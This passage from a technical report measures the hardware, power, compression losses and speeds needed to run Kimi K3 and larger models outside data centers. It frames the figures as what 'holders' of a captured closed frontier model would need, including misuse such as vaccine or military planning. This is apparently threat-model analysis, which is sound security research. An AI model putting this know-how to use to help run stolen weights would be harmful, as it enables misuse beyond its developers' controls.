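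Adding chips beyond the minimum of eight would hardly speed up a single conversation, so the holders would lose little by having only one server. If an opponent's model ran faster, neither side could change the gap much by adding chips to the same conversation.

K3 also generates many tokens per answer, because it always reasons first and users cannot turn this off. Taboga reports that K3 generated about 130 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, roughly twice the median for other models. At 111 tokens per second, a problem that needs 20,000 tokens would take 3 minutes.

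### Speculative decoding

vLLM raised the speed on 16 chips from 118 to 370 tokens per second, and on eight chips from 111 to 331, through speculative decoding. This technique uses a small, fast model to guess the next several tokens and has the large model check all the guesses in one pass.

Suppose K3 has written "Water boils at 100 degrees" and the small model proposes seven more tokens: "Celsius", "at", "sea", "level", "and", "normal", "pressure". K3 can process all seven together, just as it processes a prompt, and calculate which token it would have written at each position. If its tokens match through "level" but its next one is a full stop, the software keeps the first four proposed tokens, adds the full stop and discards the rest, so one pass produces five tokens instead of one.

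The text is as good as K3's normal output, because K3 checks every guessed token and the rule for accepting guesses leaves the probability of each possible text unchanged. A bad guess only wastes time. The arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode, so checking several tokens together takes much less time than writing them one by one.

Checking eight positions requires reading more experts than checking one, because the router selects 16 separately for each position. If the router spread its choices evenly, the eight positions would use about 120 different experts per layer, and a pass would read around 305 GB instead of 137 GB, a little over twice the traffic for up to eight tokens.

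The gain depends on how predictable the text is. vLLM's small model, DSpark, produced about 4.7 accepted tokens per pass on code and similar material but only about 2.6 on creative writing. vLLM's benchmark commands use predictable prompts for the fast run and random text for the plain one, so 370 tokens per second is close to the best case. If each pass takes the same time on other material, creative writing would run at roughly 200 tokens per second. Work on new problems, where the next step is hard to guess, may also be closer to 200 than 370.

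To get this speedup, the holders would need a small draft model that predicts their model's output well. DSpark uses K3's internal calculations, so it has to be trained specifically for K3. A company called Inferact did this and published the result. People who copied a closed model would want to copy its draft model too, if it has one. Without one, they could still run the captured model, but more slowly.

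### Power and price

NVIDIA rates its eight-chip B300 server, the DGX B300, at about 14 kilowatts, not counting cooling. A dozen American homes use about that much on average, and a modest diesel generator can supply it. If the server runs K3 at the speed vLLM measured without speculative decoding, a 20,000-token answer takes about 0.7 kilowatt-hours. An installation of 32 H100s would need up to about 41 kilowatts, since each of its four eight-chip NVIDIA servers can draw 10.2.

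Runpod charged $71.92 per hour for eight B300s, or about $52,000 per month and $630,000 per year. Hyperstack charged $80 per hour for 32 H100s, or $64 if it could take the machines back at any time. At these prices, a small business could afford to run K3 today. Renting would not help the holders, because rented servers are in data centers, so they would have to possess the machine. NVIDIA does not publish a list price, but a server that rents for $630,000 per year probably costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy.

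### Smaller and larger models

A smaller model would need less hardware. Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At 8 bits per weight, it would take up about 1 TB, which fits in the memory of one server with eight B200s. In K3's mixture of formats, it would take up about 560 GB, which fits on four B200s. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. In K3's formats, it would take up about 900 GB, which also fits on eight B200s.

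No open model seems to be larger than K3. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* called it by far the biggest open model at its release, and K3.1 Pro is the same size. NDTV mentions that the Chinese company MiniMax plans a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, which would be slightly smaller.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose the sizes of their best models, so a captured one might be smaller than K3 or several times as large. It might also use more bits per weight, because its developer has plenty of memory and may not have trained it for 4 bits. The table gives the number of B300s for several cases, assuming the number has to double each time, as it does for K3.

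| Parameters | With K3's formats | At 8 bits throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion (K3) | 1.6 TB, 8 chips | 2.8 TB, 16 chips |
| 5.6 trillion | 3.1 TB, 16 chips | 5.6 TB, 32 chips |
| 11.2 trillion | 6.2 TB, 32 chips | 11.2 TB, 64 chips |

Software that divided the model less evenly could run it on fewer chips. For example, 24 B300s have 6.9 TB of memory, enough for the 5.6 TB model. But in the worst case shown, the holders would need eight servers and about 112 kilowatts.

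They would also have to connect the servers. Tensor parallelism across servers needs a very fast network, because the chips exchange results in every layer. NVIDIA sells racks that link 72 GB300s with such a network, and one rack has enough memory for any model in the table, but few of these racks would be outside the large data centers. Pipeline parallelism needs only a modest network, because each server passes on a small intermediate result after finishing its layers. But in a single conversation, only one server works at a time. A model with four times K3's active weights, in the same formats, would have to read about 550 GB per token at one server's 64 TB per second, which would limit it to about 117 tokens per second without speculative decoding. K3 reached only a quarter of its own limit on eight chips. At the same fraction, the larger model would write about 29 tokens per second,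 still several times faster than a person reads.

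## How far can a model be compressed before it loses its abilities?

Holders who could not find a server with eight B300s would have to make the model smaller. The usual way is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits and so less precisely. The table shows how much space this saves for a model with one trillion parameters. Its last column gives actual file sizes for two earlier Moonshot models, from Unsloth's *Kimi K2* and Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*.

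| Bits per weight | Weights alone | A real file near that precision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | – |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 1,090 GB (Kimi K2) |
| 4 | 500 GB | 595 GB (Kimi K2.6) |
| 3 | 375 GB | – |
| 2 | 250 GB | 340 GB (Kimi K2.6) |

The real files are larger mainly because they keep some layers in more bits than the table's first column suggests.

How much the holders could shrink a captured model depends on the precision of the weights they get. Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits per weight, but Moonshot publishes it mostly in 4 bits, at 1.56 TB. The published version is already nearly three quarters smaller, and any further compression would start from weights with little precision to spare. A model captured in 8 or 16 bits would have more room to shrink.

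### Rounding eight weights

Four bits can represent 16 different values. A simple scheme stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, with one scale shared by a group of weights. In the group below, the weight furthest from zero is −0.70, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. The software divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. To use the weights later, it multiplies the whole numbers by the scale.

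| Original | 4-bit value | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| −0.13 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| −0.36 | −4 | −0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

Engineers usually summarise the damage as a relative weight error, which Liu, Gagnon and colleagues (2025), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation*, write as

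‖W − Ŵ‖ ÷ ‖W‖,

where W stands for the original weights, Ŵ for the restored ones, and the bars for the square root of the sum of squares. Here that is √0.0052 ÷ √0.9232, or 7.5 percent. With 2 bits there are only four values to choose from. If they are evenly spaced between −0.70 and 0.70, the error rises to 39 percent.

A single large weight can make the other weights in its group less accurate. If the fourth weight were −7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other seven weights would round to zero. Formats therefore use small groups, such as K3's groups of 32, although smaller groups need more scales, which take up space.

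### Better ways to round

Simple rounding treats every weight as equally important. Calibration methods run sample text through the model, record each layer's inputs, and choose the rounded values that change the layer's output on that text the least.

GPTQ, one of the best-known methods, rounds the weights in order and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. Suppose the second and third weights in the example always receive the same input, so that only their sum, −0.06, matters. Simple rounding gives −0.10 and 0.10, which add up to 0. GPTQ rounds the second weight to −0.10, subtracts the resulting error of 0.03 from the third, and then rounds the resulting 0.04 to 0. The sum is now −0.10, which is closer to −0.06, but the weight error for the whole group has risen from 7.5 to 10 percent. AWQ, another common method, finds the weights that multiply the largest inputs,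 scales them up before rounding so that they lose less precision, and scales their inputs down to match.

Compressors can also give some parts of the model more bits than others. In *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, the developer qtum stored the selectable experts of Moonshot AI's K3 at about 1.6 bits per weight, but kept attention at about 4 and the always-active shared experts at about 5. The router stayed at 32 bits because rounding errors there would send tokens to the wrong experts. How the bits are divided matters a great deal at low precision. According to Unsloth's guide to K3, another group's 619 GB version had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 55, while Unsloth's own 594 GB version scored 2.6. Unsloth was evaluating a competitor, but the gap is too large to be a matter of opinion.

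Which experts should get the extra bits depends on the task. Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Expert Quantization for Scalable Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, counted how often a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba used each expert. In the layer they show, the ten most-used experts for general text, for mathematics and for code did not overlap at all. Their system tracks usage and keeps the busiest experts at higher precision. On an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model it scored 77.57 percent, against 73.09 percent for fixed precision in a similar amount of memory. Holders who wanted the model for programming should therefore calibrate it on code.

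Vector quantization rounds several weights together. The WASTE engine, free software that runs K3 from a laptop's disk, uses a method of this kind. A user on the discussion board of Moonshot AI's model page posted a review of its code written by another language model. According to that review, WASTE replaces each run of eight weights with the closest match from a codebook of 256 stored patterns. A second codebook approximates the error left by the first, and a third approximates the error that still remains. Each choice among 256 patterns takes 8 bits, so three choices take 24 bits for eight weights, or 3 bits per weight. Because the patterns come from the model's own weights, they can fit common combinations more closely than evenly spaced values can.

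Finally, a developer can train the model to tolerate rounding, as Moonshot did with K3's experts. The forward pass uses rounded weights while the training software adjusts a more precise copy, so the model learns weights that still work after rounding. Holders of a captured model would struggle to repeat this because it requires training hardware, but a small group could use the other methods. On a server with eight H100s and 2 TB of ordinary memory, qtum took about 11 hours to calibrate K3 and less than three to convert it.

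### Measured losses

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. A score of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and a score of 2 means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

*Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compares three compressed versions of one Qwen model on 88 prompts. Each version used the same number of bits for every expert. The average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose by 0.05 at 4 bits, 0.18 at 3 bits and 0.94 at 2 bits, so perplexity rose by about 5, 20 and 157 percent. At 3 bits the median rise in loss was 0.14, below the average, so the loss must have risen much more on some prompts than on most.

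Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on short tests, mostly multiple-choice questions about common sense, for three older mixture-of-experts models. Using GPTQ at 2 bits throughout, they found:

| Model | Original | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 70.03% | 34.41% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 72.62% | 37.10% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 59.63% | 38.50% |

Guessing would score around 35 percent, because several of these tests offer only two choices. So at a uniform 2 bits, the two Mixtral models had lost nearly all the abilities that the tests measure. Liu and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by storing a small correction for each expert and applying it only to the experts that the router weighted most heavily. On Mixtral 8×7B, this gained 8.24 percentage points over another 2-bit method, but only 0.45 points at 3 bits, where compression had done much less damage.

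Careful allocation of bits does better. Unsloth measured several versions of K3, and the average number of bits in this table follows from the file sizes:

| File | Average bits | Perplexity | Rise | Same next token as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB (original) | 4.5 | 1.46 | – | – |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 1.74 | 19% | 90.4% |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 2.13 | 46% | 84.1% |
| 649 GB | 1.9 | 2.36 | 62% | 81.2% |
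| 594 GB | 1.7 | 2.58 | 77% | 78.9% |

At an average of 2.5 bits, K3 lost about as much by this measure as Huang and colleagues' Qwen model did at 3 bits. Other models may lose more at similar precision. Unsloth's 340 GB version of Kimi K2.6 averages 2.7 bits, slightly more than the 861 GB version of K3, but its perplexity rose by 31 percent.

The last column shows how often each compressed version and the original rank the same next token as most likely. It doesn't measure how much of the original's ability remains, although King of Computer Media's *Open-Source Startup Runs 2.8-Trillion-Parameter Kimi K3 Locally on a Mac Studio* (2026) describes the smallest file as retaining about 78.9 percent of the original's capabilities. Many disagreements are harmless, such as "large" for "big", but a single wrong digit can spoil a calculation.

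The result also depends on the test text. When qtum tested the same 594 GB file on Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose by 40 percent instead of 77 percent. The uncompressed K3 had a perplexity of only 1.35 on those articles, so it had probably memorised much of the text. If so, the test measures how well compression preserves memorised passages and gives the holders little evidence of how the model would handle new problems.

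### Weight error in the WASTE conversion

WASTE's version of K3 stores the experts at 3 bits and takes up 982 GiB (about 1,054 GB). Its developers report a weight error of 19.4 percent for the experts and say that storing them at 4 bits would have reduced it to 15.2 percent. The 15.2 percent figure presumably refers to re-encoding the experts in a different 4-bit format, because keeping Moonshot's own 4-bit weights would cause no error.

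These percentages do not mean that the model has lost a fifth of its ability, because weight error counts every weight equally, even those whose inputs are too small to matter. The GPTQ example shows that weight error can rise while the output improves. Weight error also ignores what the weights are for. In *The WASTE inference engine*, Bambini writes that output quality collapsed when he reduced the layers outside the selectable experts from 4 bits to 3, although the experts themselves ran at 3. He attributes this to Moonshot having trained only the experts for low precision. Another possible reason is that every token passes through the other layers, so their errors affect every token.

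Bambini also considered giving some experts 3 bits and others 2. The weight error was so uniform across experts that the best allocation hardly beat a random one, and he dropped the idea. *Kimi K3 Alis MLX Dynamic* instead ranks the experts by running sample text through the compressed model, then keeps the most sensitive tenth at 4 bits and the rest at 2, for a total of 948.5 GB. Experts with similar weight errors could still differ in how much those errors affect the model's answers.

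WASTE's developers also report that the engine's final outputs match those of a reference program to within a few millionths. The reference program must use the same compressed weights, because a 19 percent weight error would change the original model's outputs by more than that. The comparison therefore tests whether the engine calculates correctly. As an example of what the 3-bit model can still do, Bambini shows it naming the capital of Italy.

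### Long tasks

A model that works on a hard problem may write 20,000 tokens before it answers. Suppose that compression adds a chance p of an unrecoverable mistake at each token. The chance of getting through n tokens without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If compression adds a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token of an error that ruins the answer, a 200-token answer avoids such an error 98 percent of the time, but a 20,000-token answer does so only 14 percent of the time. A short multiple-choice test would therefore show little difference between the original and the compressed model. This calculation is too pessimistic for models that check their work and correct mistakes, but compression could also weaken that ability.

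Nobody seems to have published a side-by-side comparison of K3's scores at 4, 3 and 2 bits on a standard reasoning or agent benchmark. Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* compares Unsloth's 1-bit version with the original on one prompt, a request for an animation of a bursting aquarium. The best evidence on long tasks comes from people who removed experts from K3, with or without also reducing the number of bits per weight.

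### Removing whole experts

K3 rarely uses some of the 896 selectable experts in each layer. In the layer that qtum describes, the busiest expert received 57,948 tokens of the sample text and the least busy received 52. Deleting rarely used experts, which engineers call pruning, makes the file smaller without rounding anything. The router then chooses 16 from those that remain.

REAP, a method from the chip company Cerebras, decides which to delete. It runs sample text through the model and scores each expert by the size of its output times the weight that the router gives it. The lowest scorers go. Several developers have pruned K3 with REAP or a similar score:

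| Experts kept | Bits in the experts | Size | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 832 | 1.6 | 540 GB | No measurable rise in perplexity over all 896 |
| 640 | 1.6 | 441 GB | Solves 5 of 8 programming tasks |
| 242 | 4 | 451 GB | Gets stuck repeating itself |
| 224 | 4 | 475 GB | Chinese fails, code repairs go wrong |
| 179 | 4 | 350 GB | Repetitive and off-topic answers |
| 160 | 2 | 181 GB | Writes simple code, fails at a simple fact |

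The 350 and 451 GB versions come from the startup Pipe Network. King of Computer Media reports that the company's documentation describes repetitive lists, answers that wander from the question and weaker language overall, though code kept a coherent structure. There seems to be no independent benchmark of either size, but hellohazime compares a 640-expert version with a slightly larger 4-bit version in *Kimi-K3-REAP640-IQ1_S-GGUF*. The 4-bit version, which has 242 experts and is probably Pipe Network's, got stuck in a loop on a request from a programming agent, software that lets the model use tools and edit files. The 640-expert version handled the same request correctly, so in this test keeping more experts at 1.6 bits worked better than keeping fewer at 4 bits.

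The eight programming tasks, real freelance jobs from the SWE-Lancer set, come closest to testing the model on long work. Three were tasks that a 2-bit version of the older Kimi K2.7 had solved, and the pruned K3 solved all of them. The other five were the lowest-priced tasks that the older model had failed, and the pruned K3 solved two. So a K3 reduced to 28 percent of its original size can still complete some real programming work. But hellohazime did not run the original K3 on these tasks, so nobody knows how many of the three failures compression caused.

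Heavier pruning removes particular kinds of knowledge. runrunway, in *Kimi-K3-REAP-224experts*, scored experts for removal using sample text that was over 99 percent English, so experts that specialised in other languages scored near zero and were removed first. When asked for a story in Chinese, the model wrote a heading and then repeated one character about 2,400 times, while its internal reasoning in English stayed coherent. In English, it usually wrote working code but sometimes damaged a file further while trying to repair it.

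MLX Community's *Kimi-K3 MLX*, the page for the 160-expert version, explains the loss of facts with an estimate that each token can reach only about 8 of the 16 experts the full model would have used for it. The compressed model still began a correct function for merging overlapping ranges of numbers, but when given "The capital of France is", it only repeated the words. The page estimates that full ability would need about 376 experts, far more than either of Pipe Network's versions has.

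Long answers also degrade the most when parts of a model are removed. *Kimi K2.6 519B NVFP4*, FriendliAI's page for a version of Kimi K2.6 with about half its parameters removed, advises users to keep answers short and to stop the model if it starts to loop. It says the real fix is to restore some of the deleted experts.

### How many bits are enough

For demanding work, the evidence supports keeping about 4 bits per weight in the experts and more in the router and attention layers. Moonshot publishes K3 in this form, and Huang and colleagues found only a small loss at 4 bits even in a model whose experts were all rounded the same way.

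Three bits is a reasonable second choice if memory is short. The rise in perplexity is moderate, but the effect on long tasks is unknown. An average of 2.5 bits might work nearly as well if the bits are allocated carefully, and it would let K3 fit on four B300s instead of eight. Below 2 bits the model can still be useful, as the freelance tasks show, but it is likely to make more mistakes, so its holders should check its work. If they had to go that low, they should remove only the least used experts.

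The holders could detect crude damage quickly. AtomicBot-ai's *kimi k3 gguf* describes perplexity as a routine check after conversion, because a broken file scores in the tens or hundreds. qtum tried a format that stores little more than the sign of each weight, and its perplexity was around 500,000.

Detecting subtler damage requires comparing the compressed model with the original, so they should keep the full file even if they could never use it for daily work. They could run the same text through both versions and count how often the predictions differ. The original does not have to fit in memory, because the software can load one layer at a time and run the whole text through it before loading the next. The scripts that chose hellohazime's experts processed the full 1.56 TB model this way, using at most about 58 GB of memory. Reading the file once from the fast laptop disk that Bambini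 measured would take about two minutes, and the arithmetic would probably take longer.

Such a comparison covers only the subjects in the text. Someone who tested runrunway's model only on English code would not have noticed that it had lost its Chinese. The holders would need test problems from every field where they planned to rely on the model, including some that take tens of thousands of tokens to solve. Programs are fairly easy to check because people can run them. But a flawed vaccine design or military plan might look as convincing as a sound one, and holders who knew enough to tell the difference would have less need for the model.

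## How fast do very large models run on consumer computers, alone or pooled?

Even at 3 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about a terabyte, while an ordinary home computer has at most a few dozen gigabytes of memory. People with only such computers could keep most of the weights on disk and load them as needed, or link enough machines to hold the model in their combined memory. Hobbyists have tried both since Moonshot published K3 in July 2026. A single laptop at first generated about one token every three seconds, and a set of 80 gaming graphics cards generated about 20 tokens per second.

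### Graphics memory, main memory and disk

A computer with a graphics card can keep weights in the card's own memory, in the main memory next to the processor, or on the disk. The disk usually has the most room and is by far the slowest. In Moonshot's format K3 reads about 137 GB of weights for each token, so reading speed alone sets a minimum time per token, even on a device large enough to hold the whole model:

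| Where the weights are | Reading speed | Time to read 137 GB |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 1,800 GB/s | 0.08 seconds |
| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra chip | 819 GB/s | 0.17 seconds |
| NVIDIA GB10 desktop | 273 GB/s | 0.5 seconds |
| Internal disk of a MacBook Pro | 12.8 GB/s | 11 seconds |
| Disk in a USB enclosure | 0.94 GB/s | 2.4 minutes |

The figure for the gaming card comes from King of Computer Media's *How much does it cost to deploy your own Kimi K3?* (2026). Willison's figures for the two desktops come from EXO, which makes software for linking computers. Bambini measured the disks by reading expert-sized pieces from scattered positions, because a mixture-of-experts model reads from a disk that way.

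The free program llama.cpp offloads weights from graphics memory to main memory. A developer of the WASTE engine explains on the discussion board of Moonshot AI's model page that the processor then does the arithmetic for those weights. Only intermediate results, a few kilobytes per layer, have to cross the slow connection to the graphics card for each token, rather than the weights themselves. Processors are much weaker than graphics cards at arithmetic, but writing a single token needs little arithmetic for each byte read. Main memory still has to hold everything that does not fit on the card, about 1.5 TB for the full K3.

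WASTE offloads from main memory to disk. A disk cannot calculate, so the weights have to travel into memory whenever a token needs them.

Both kinds of offloading would be very slow for a model that used all its weights for every token. If K3 worked that way, WASTE's version would need more than 75 seconds per token on the laptop's internal disk. But for each token, K3 uses only 16 of the 896 selectable experts in each layer. At 3 bits per weight, those experts total about 17 GB, which the same disk reads in 1.3 seconds. The weights used for every token, which Bambini calls the trunk, fit in 27 GB of memory because WASTE also compresses them, mostly to 4 bits.

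### One token through WASTE

Bambini ran K3 on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. He asked for the capital of Italy, and the model took 49 seconds to produce a 16-token answer. For each of those tokens, the engine does the following in every layer:

1. It runs the attention part of the layer from the trunk, which is already in memory.
2. The router scores the 896 experts and selects 16.
3. The engine looks for those 16 in its cache, an area of memory where it keeps experts from recent tokens, and reads the missing ones from disk. Each takes up about 12 megabytes and lies in one piece on the disk, so one read is enough.
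4. The processor multiplies the token's list of numbers by the experts' weights, adds up the results and goes on to the next layer.

Each token needs 1,472 experts across the 92 layers that use them. In an early version of the engine, rebuilding the experts' weights from WASTE's stored patterns took most of the calculation time. The engine now multiplies the input by each pattern once, stores the products in a table and looks them up. Together with other improvements, this cut the time per token on a smaller model, Kimi-Linear, from 2.15 seconds to about 0.12 seconds.

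At its release, WASTE ran K3 at 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second. In a profile from the project's documentation, reading experts from disk took 53.5 percent of the time, multiplying by the experts' weights took 20 percent, and the Kimi Delta Attention layers took 14.5 percent. So even an infinitely fast disk would have raised the speed to only about 0.7 tokens per second.

Before K3's release, the developers tested Kimi-Linear and used the results to predict that K3 would run at 1 to 1.5 tokens per second. Bambini writes that they underestimated both the size of the trunk, which left less memory for the cache, and the computing time that remains when the disk is not the bottleneck. Other predictions scaled up from a small model could fail in the same way. The discussion board also contains projections for other computers, but a language model wrote them and nobody in the thread had tested them.

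### What caching and prefetching gain

The developers have since renamed the engine, and its GitHub page, *WARP*, gives a newer speed of 0.45 to 0.62 tokens per second on the same kind of laptop. The question about Italy now takes 27 seconds. The page does not show how much each change contributed to the improvement, but one addition is prefetching. While one layer is calculating, the engine predicts which experts the next layer will need and starts reading them. The model's own router still selects the experts, so a wrong prediction wastes a read but doesn't change the answer.

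More cache helps much less than one might expect:

| Expert cache | Found in cache, at release | Speed, at release | Found in cache, later version | Speed, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 GB | 0% | 0.31 | 29% | 0.56–0.58 |
| 17.3 GB | 13% | 0.32 | 36% | 0.63 |
| 23.3 GB | 27% | 0.11–0.14 | 38% | 0.07–0.09 |
| 29.3 GB | 37% | 0.04 | 41% | 0.07–0.08 |

At release, a cache smaller than the 17 GB that one token uses didn't help, because the engine overwrote each expert before the next token could reuse it. The later version finds 29 percent of the experts it needs even in a small cache, perhaps because the count includes experts that prefetching has just loaded. In both versions, speed collapses when the cache exceeds 17 GB, because the laptop's operating system runs short of memory and starts compressing the cache or moving parts of it to disk. The engine may then have to read an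 expert from disk even though it counts that expert as cached. A laptop with 128 GB of memory should be able to use a larger cache, but the project page gives no speed for one.

K3 runs faster when it uses fewer experts per token, but its predictions change. With 8 experts instead of 16, it ran at 0.89 tokens per second and continued the test prompts with the same text as with 16. With 4, it reached 1.06 tokens per second but stopped following the prompt within a few tokens. The developers kept 16 as the default because using 8 altered the model's predictions about twice as much as a form of compression they had already rejected.

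Speculative decoding would speed up generation far less here than on data-center chips. If the router chose experts evenly, checking eight guessed tokens would take about 7.5 times as many disk reads as writing one, while vLLM's draft model yields only 2.6 to 4.7 tokens per pass. Real text reuses experts more often. In one WASTE test, processing a 16-token prompt as a block took 2.35 times fewer reads. A developer therefore expects a modest gain. WASTE did not support speculative decoding at release.

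Using the laptop's graphics processor didn't help either. Bambini's version for it ran 22 percent slower than the version for the ordinary processor, because K3 needs hundreds of small calculations that must run one after another.

The laptop is even less suited to processing long prompts. According to the project page, each position an image occupies in a prompt takes about 2.8 seconds to process, and these positions pass through the model like text. At that rate, a 10,000-token document would take nearly eight hours. Processing the prompt in blocks saves some disk reads, but the savings are limited because different tokens use different experts, and the laptop must still do all the arithmetic.

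Smaller models run faster from disk. Willison (2026) reports about 1.7 tokens per second for Kimi K2.5, a 1-trillion-parameter model, on a MacBook with 128 GB of memory. He also mentions an iPhone that ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model at 0.6 tokens per second.

WASTE's practical requirements are modest for people who have only laptops. It needs no graphics card, and no other software once the weights are in its format. Converting the original K3 files took the test laptop 4.7 hours. The holders would need about 1 TB of fast internal storage, plus 1.42 TB of temporary space, which can be on a slow external drive. But WASTE only supports the designs of K3 and Kimi-Linear. According to its developer, even DeepSeek's models, whose design is closest, would need some adaptation, and a model with ordinary attention would need new code for that part. To run a captured model from another company,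 the holders would probably need a programmer who understood its design.

### Computers with a terabyte of main memory

Servers that hold the whole model in main memory don't have to read it from disk as they run. In another thread on Moonshot AI's board, a user proposes running K3 on a used server with two processors, 1.5 TB of memory and two old V100 graphics cards. The user, who had not yet built the machine, predicts 3 to 6 tokens per second for a total price of $6,230 to $9,150.

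The prediction assumes about 50 billion active parameters, or 25 GB per token. That roughly covers the selected experts but leaves out most of the 111 GB of other weights that K3 uses for every token. The two cards hold 64 GB in total, so about 47 GB of those weights would have to stay in main memory with the experts. At the predicted 300 to 340 GB per second, reading 73 GB per token would limit the server to 4 to 5 tokens per second, even without other delays. Compressing the always-used weights to 4 bits would fit them on the cards and raise the limit, but it would reduce accuracy somewhat.

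The price also looks too low. One commenter quotes about $1,800 for a used 128 GB memory module, which comes to nearly $22,000 for 1.5 TB. Another estimates $50,000 for newer memory.

Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarises a user's test of a 2-bit K3 on a similar but newer machine, with 768 GB of memory and two RTX 5090 cards. The model wrote about 4 tokens per second and read prompts at 50 to 70 tokens per second. The standard benchmark program crashed during the test, so these are the user's own readings. The post about the used server predicts prompt reading at 800 to 1,400 tokens per second on much older cards, which seems very unlikely given this result.

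The earlier and smaller Kimi K2.5 runs comfortably on such hardware. *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference* describes a server with a single 16-core processor and 768 GB of fast memory, more than enough to hold the 4-bit model. A later note about the same processor, *Why DeepSeek-V3.2 Appears Slower Than Kimi-K2.5*, reports a steady 10 to 13 tokens per second for K2.5. K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, less than a third of K3's 104 billion, which probably explains most of the difference in speed between the two models.

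### Linked desktops

Apple's Mac Studio is a desktop whose processor and graphics share one large, fast memory. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling (2025) linked four of them, on loan from Apple, that cost just under $40,000 in total. They ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a 1-trillion-parameter model, at around 30 tokens per second. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* gives the exact speeds as 21.6 tokens per second on two Macs and 28.3 on four.

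Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* reports that the whole cluster drew under 500 watts in Geerling's tests. Geerling's article says only that a Mac Studio runs on less than 250 watts, so four could draw up to 1,000 watts. Both totals are far below the 14 kilowatts that the smallest data-center server running K3 draws.

Doubling the number of Macs raised the speed by only about 30 percent, because machines that share every layer must repeatedly exchange results, about 186 times per token for K3. Geerling gives a delay of 300 microseconds for an ordinary connection between Macs and under 50 for RDMA, which lets one computer read another's memory directly. Over 186 exchanges, the longer delay adds up to 56 milliseconds, which alone would keep K3 below 18 tokens per second, while the shorter one adds up to 9 milliseconds. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter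 model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, found a similar effect with Kimi K2, which ran at 5 tokens per second over a standard connection and 25 with RDMA.

The method was new and unstable when Geerling tried it, and he had to restart the whole cluster repeatedly. He could only cable the Macs directly to each other, which limited him to four.

Alex Ziskind, who tests AI hardware, later ran K3 on four Mac Studios with 512 GB each. According to *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster*, an account of the test by the software company MindStudio, he used an 817 GB version that keeps all the experts. The cluster processed prompts at about 238 tokens per second and generated text at about 14.7. Each Mac had cost around $16,000, and Apple no longer sells that configuration.

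Fitting the model into memory does not guarantee such speeds. Pipe Network loaded its pruned versions of K3 into a single 512 GB Mac Studio, but King of Computer Media reports that they ran at only 0.14 to 0.20 tokens per second, slower than WASTE on a laptop. That Mac should need at most 0.17 seconds per token to read the active weights, but each token took at least 5 seconds, so the software is probably at fault.

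NVIDIA's GB10 desktops have 128 GB of memory each. *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, a thread on NVIDIA's user forum, describes how a user combined his eight with his brother's eight to run K3 in its original format. The cluster generated about 15 tokens per second in short conversations. After 64,000 tokens, it slowed to 8.78 tokens per second but still processed new text at 761.

The builder had first measured over 21 tokens per second. He then noticed that the model had been repeating itself, and repeated text is easy for the draft model used in speculative decoding to predict. Other speed records from home builders could contain the same mistake, since few of them publish the model's output.

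GB10s process prompts faster than Macs because they do arithmetic faster, while Macs have faster memory. EXO rates a GB10 at about 100 trillion FLOP per second and an M3 Ultra at 26 trillion. Willison writes that EXO's engineers therefore used both. The GB10 processes the prompt and sends the finished KV cache to the Mac, layer by layer, and the Mac generates the answer. Holders with mixed equipment could divide the work the same way.

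Gaming cards are much more common than either machine. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, a user called Ning announced that the full model was running on 80 RTX 5090s connected by ordinary Ethernet. In his post, quoted by King of Computer Media, he reported 20 tokens per second for one conversation before any tuning. The site estimates that the hardware costs $200,000 to $250,000 and the electricity more than $10,000 per month.

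The same article attributes the low speed to the cards' memory bandwidth. That bandwidth would limit the system to about 13 tokens per second if the cards took turns reading their share of the weights, but to more than 1,000 if all 80 read at once. Ning's result is close to the lower figure, so most of the cards were probably idle or waiting for the network most of the time. He wrote that a week of tuning had raised another model on the same cards from 30 to 110 tokens per second, so much higher speeds may be possible.

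### From tokens per second to finished work

The table shows how long each installation would need to generate a million tokens, working on one conversation at a time. A million tokens is enough for 50 hard problems at 20,000 tokens each. The last row shows data-center chips without speculative decoding, for comparison.

| Installation | Model | Tokens written per second | Time for 1 million | Prompt tokens read per second |
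|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro, WASTE at release | K3, 3 bits | 0.33 | 35 days | – |
| MacBook Pro, later version | K3, 3 bits | 0.6 | 19 days | about 0.36 |
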